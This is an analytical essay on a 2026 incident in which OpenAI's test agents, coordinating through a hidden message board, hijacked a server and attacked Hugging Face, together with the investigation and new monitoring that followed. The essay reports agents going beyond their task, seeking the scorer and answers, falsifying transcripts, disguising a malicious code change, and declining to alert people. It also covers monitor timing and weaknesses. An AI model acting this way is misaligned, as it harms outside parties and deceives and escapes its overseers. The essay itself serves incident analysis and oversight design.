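| 5 July | responders find that agents have taken control of the server | server logs, messages and transcripts | OpenAI could; responders read enough to find the break-in, and rebuilt the server |
| 8–10 July | agents start a new board and obtain login details for Hugging Face | messages and transcripts | OpenAI could; the agents read the messages |
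| 11–13 July | agents attack Hugging Face | the same, plus Hugging Face's logs | each company could read its own; Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | its public statement | anyone could; OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
| 19 July | a security tool reports unusual activity on OpenAI's server | the alert, messages and transcripts | OpenAI could; responders investigated and began stopping the test |
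| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face login details among the agents' files | those files and Hugging Face's logs | the two companies compared what they had found |

The best chance to prevent the attack was on 27 June. Unlike the staff at Knight Capital, who did not act on their warning emails, OpenAI's staff investigated the alert and identified the test responsible. They then advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI does not explain this advice. Perhaps unusual network activity seemed normal in a test of hacking.

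On 5 July, responders treated the break-in as a security problem with the server. They repaired it, and the tests resumed two days later. The leaders of incident detection and response did not know that the message board existed or how much it mattered. Agents had a new board running by the afternoon of 8 July, about 60 hours before they first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face. Once they could run their own commands there, they gained administrator access to several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

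A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. METR suspects that some outside process killed them, but doesn't know which. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day, apparently without knowing whose agents they were. This ended the attack without a full diagnosis, a week before OpenAI learnt that it was involved. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen login details and heard that they had already been cancelled.

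OpenAI was also slow to stop the agents on its own systems. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including passwords and keys. They also completed one of the test's challenges three minutes before the responders acted.

OpenAI then blocked the test, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and disabled the message board. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. No customers relied on that model, so halting it was much easier than shutting down a car engine or a stockbroker. OpenAI also had to rebuild the affected systems, because on 19 July agents running on a different model had regained control of a server by using material that earlier agents had left behind.

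### How long the messages would take to read

The first message on the main board was:

```
zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA
```

An agent that thought its task was impossible was asking for ideas. "No consumer" meant that nothing in the program used the output of the flaw the agent was supposed to exploit. Other agents seemed to understand such messages at once, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models doing similar tasks. To understand them, a person would usually need to know what the agent had been working on.

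Even if a person could read and understand each item in 30 seconds, reading 70,000 items would take 583 hours, or nearly 15 forty-hour weeks. The messages and files arrived over about five days, averaging roughly 580 an hour. One person could read 120 an hour, so keeping up would have required five people reading at all times, or a staff of about 15 working in shifts.

A large company could find 15 people, but they would also have needed the transcripts to understand the messages. METR examined about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. A token is a short piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. If each transcript were only one million tokens long, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one and 65,000 hours, or about 36 years of full-time work, to read them all. Most of these transcripts came from agents that investigators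 already knew had used the board. Before the attack, a reader would have had to find them among tens of thousands of others.

Noticing the attack would have required much less reading than following everything the agents did. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack, so someone who read five at random would have had about a 99% chance (1 − 0.4^5) of seeing at least one about it. That person would have had to know that the board existed, and software would first have had to reassemble the files, because about 87% of the raw entries were file fragments. The reader might also have failed to understand the messages or files. Still, the volume of material is a better explanation for why people couldn't follow everything than for why nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack.

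### Working out what the agents wanted

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol search every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as helping other agents or deceiving people, and then read selected passages themselves. The search used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided. The model's reports ran to well over a thousand pages, so the investigators could not check all of those either.

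To work out the purpose of a message, they traced it to the agents that had written and read it, then looked at those agents' reasoning at the time. For 93 of 100 sampled messages, the model found the exact action that had produced the message.

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's technical report also describes an attempt to find solutions. METR concluded instead that the hundreds of agents involved in the attack were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the answers, but believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had no such check.

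If the log had recorded only actions, stealing the answers would probably have looked like the main motive. Even with the agents' reasoning, their motives are not sharply distinct. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and most had several.

| Motive | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
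| Shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents were mainly seeking the scorer, and about 30 were mainly seeking solutions or earlier attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

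The agents' reasoning showed most clearly whether they knew they were doing something wrong. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none of them tried. Their candid reasoning was therefore useful only if a person or program was reading it.

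The agents' reasoning was less clear about what they expected to gain. Many had no definite idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help and just hoped to find something. Their shorthand also confused the investigators, who at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project and later learnt that it was an agent's name. The agents were not working under anything like the MIT team's codes of conduct, which would have required them to state a hypothesis before making a change.

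### How far to trust the record and its readers

Many of the agents looked for ways to falsify their transcripts because they expected the scorer to read them. METR found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All of these entries were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out having missed subtler changes. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless OpenAI's monitors use different logs from the transcripts it gave the investigators.

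The agents showed little sign of trying to falsify their reasoning. METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train models on their reasoning. An agent that has never been rewarded or penalized for its reasoning has less reason to disguise it. The reasoning in this case was therefore probably a more reliable guide to the agents' intentions than their recorded actions were.

Using GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts also caused problems, because it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, one agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description, but GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis did not clearly identify this as deceptive. Copies of the same model had also taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

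Their conclusions changed as they saw more of the record. They began with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285, which turned out to cover around 30% of the relevant activity. They discovered the successful falsifications only after OpenAI supplied another batch of about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they had already seen.

OpenAI also revised its public account. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, it added that agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services, and said that Astra, its next model, was not involved. The technical report adds that some of the agents in the separate activity on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July ran on a model from the same family as Astra, though OpenAI says the two models' later training was different.

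OpenAI set the dates that the independent investigation covered, agreed on its seven questions with the investigators, and could remove non-public information from the report. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report says so. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* argued that investigators should have the same kind of access and editorial independence as US transport-accident investigators. This seems a reasonable standard for incidents that harm another company, since the company under investigation would otherwise decide which parts of the record outsiders can read.

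### New monitoring and powers to stop

OpenAI already had programs that monitored chains of thought, but they mainly covered its staff's use of coding agents, not research tests like ExploitGym. It has since extended them to the training and testing of its most capable models, and aims to cover every use of a model with access to tools. The monitors check actions as well as reasoning.

The new procedure for a serious alert sets time limits:

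1. The monitoring system aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces.
2. For the most severe alerts, it pages staff at any hour, and they can end the experiment.
3. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers, and on tools that would let responders halt every test of a given type at once. A separate protocol will set out who may decide to pause or end an activity.

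The third step is probably the most important change. On 27 June, staff had a real alert and a good idea of its source, but let the test continue. If the system had classed the alert as severe, the new rule would have required them to pause the test unless they could show that the alert was false. They would not have needed to understand what the agents were planning.

OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been early enough, since staff would have had only 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. But OpenAI is judging its own system after the event, and it used hindsight to get better at finding this kind of behaviour. It also does not report how often the monitor raises false alarms. If OpenAI ran 20,000 agents and the monitor wrongly flagged one in 1,000, staff would receive 20 false alerts,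 which might take ten hours to check. If it wrongly flagged one in 100, they would receive 200 and might begin to dismiss them, the way the Therac-25's operators dismissed its error messages.

The monitor's performance on the July agents may also be a poor guide to its performance on later models, because those agents were unusually open in their reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become less useful for monitoring. OpenAI's monitors can still examine what a model does, but in July the agents tried to falsify the record of their actions.
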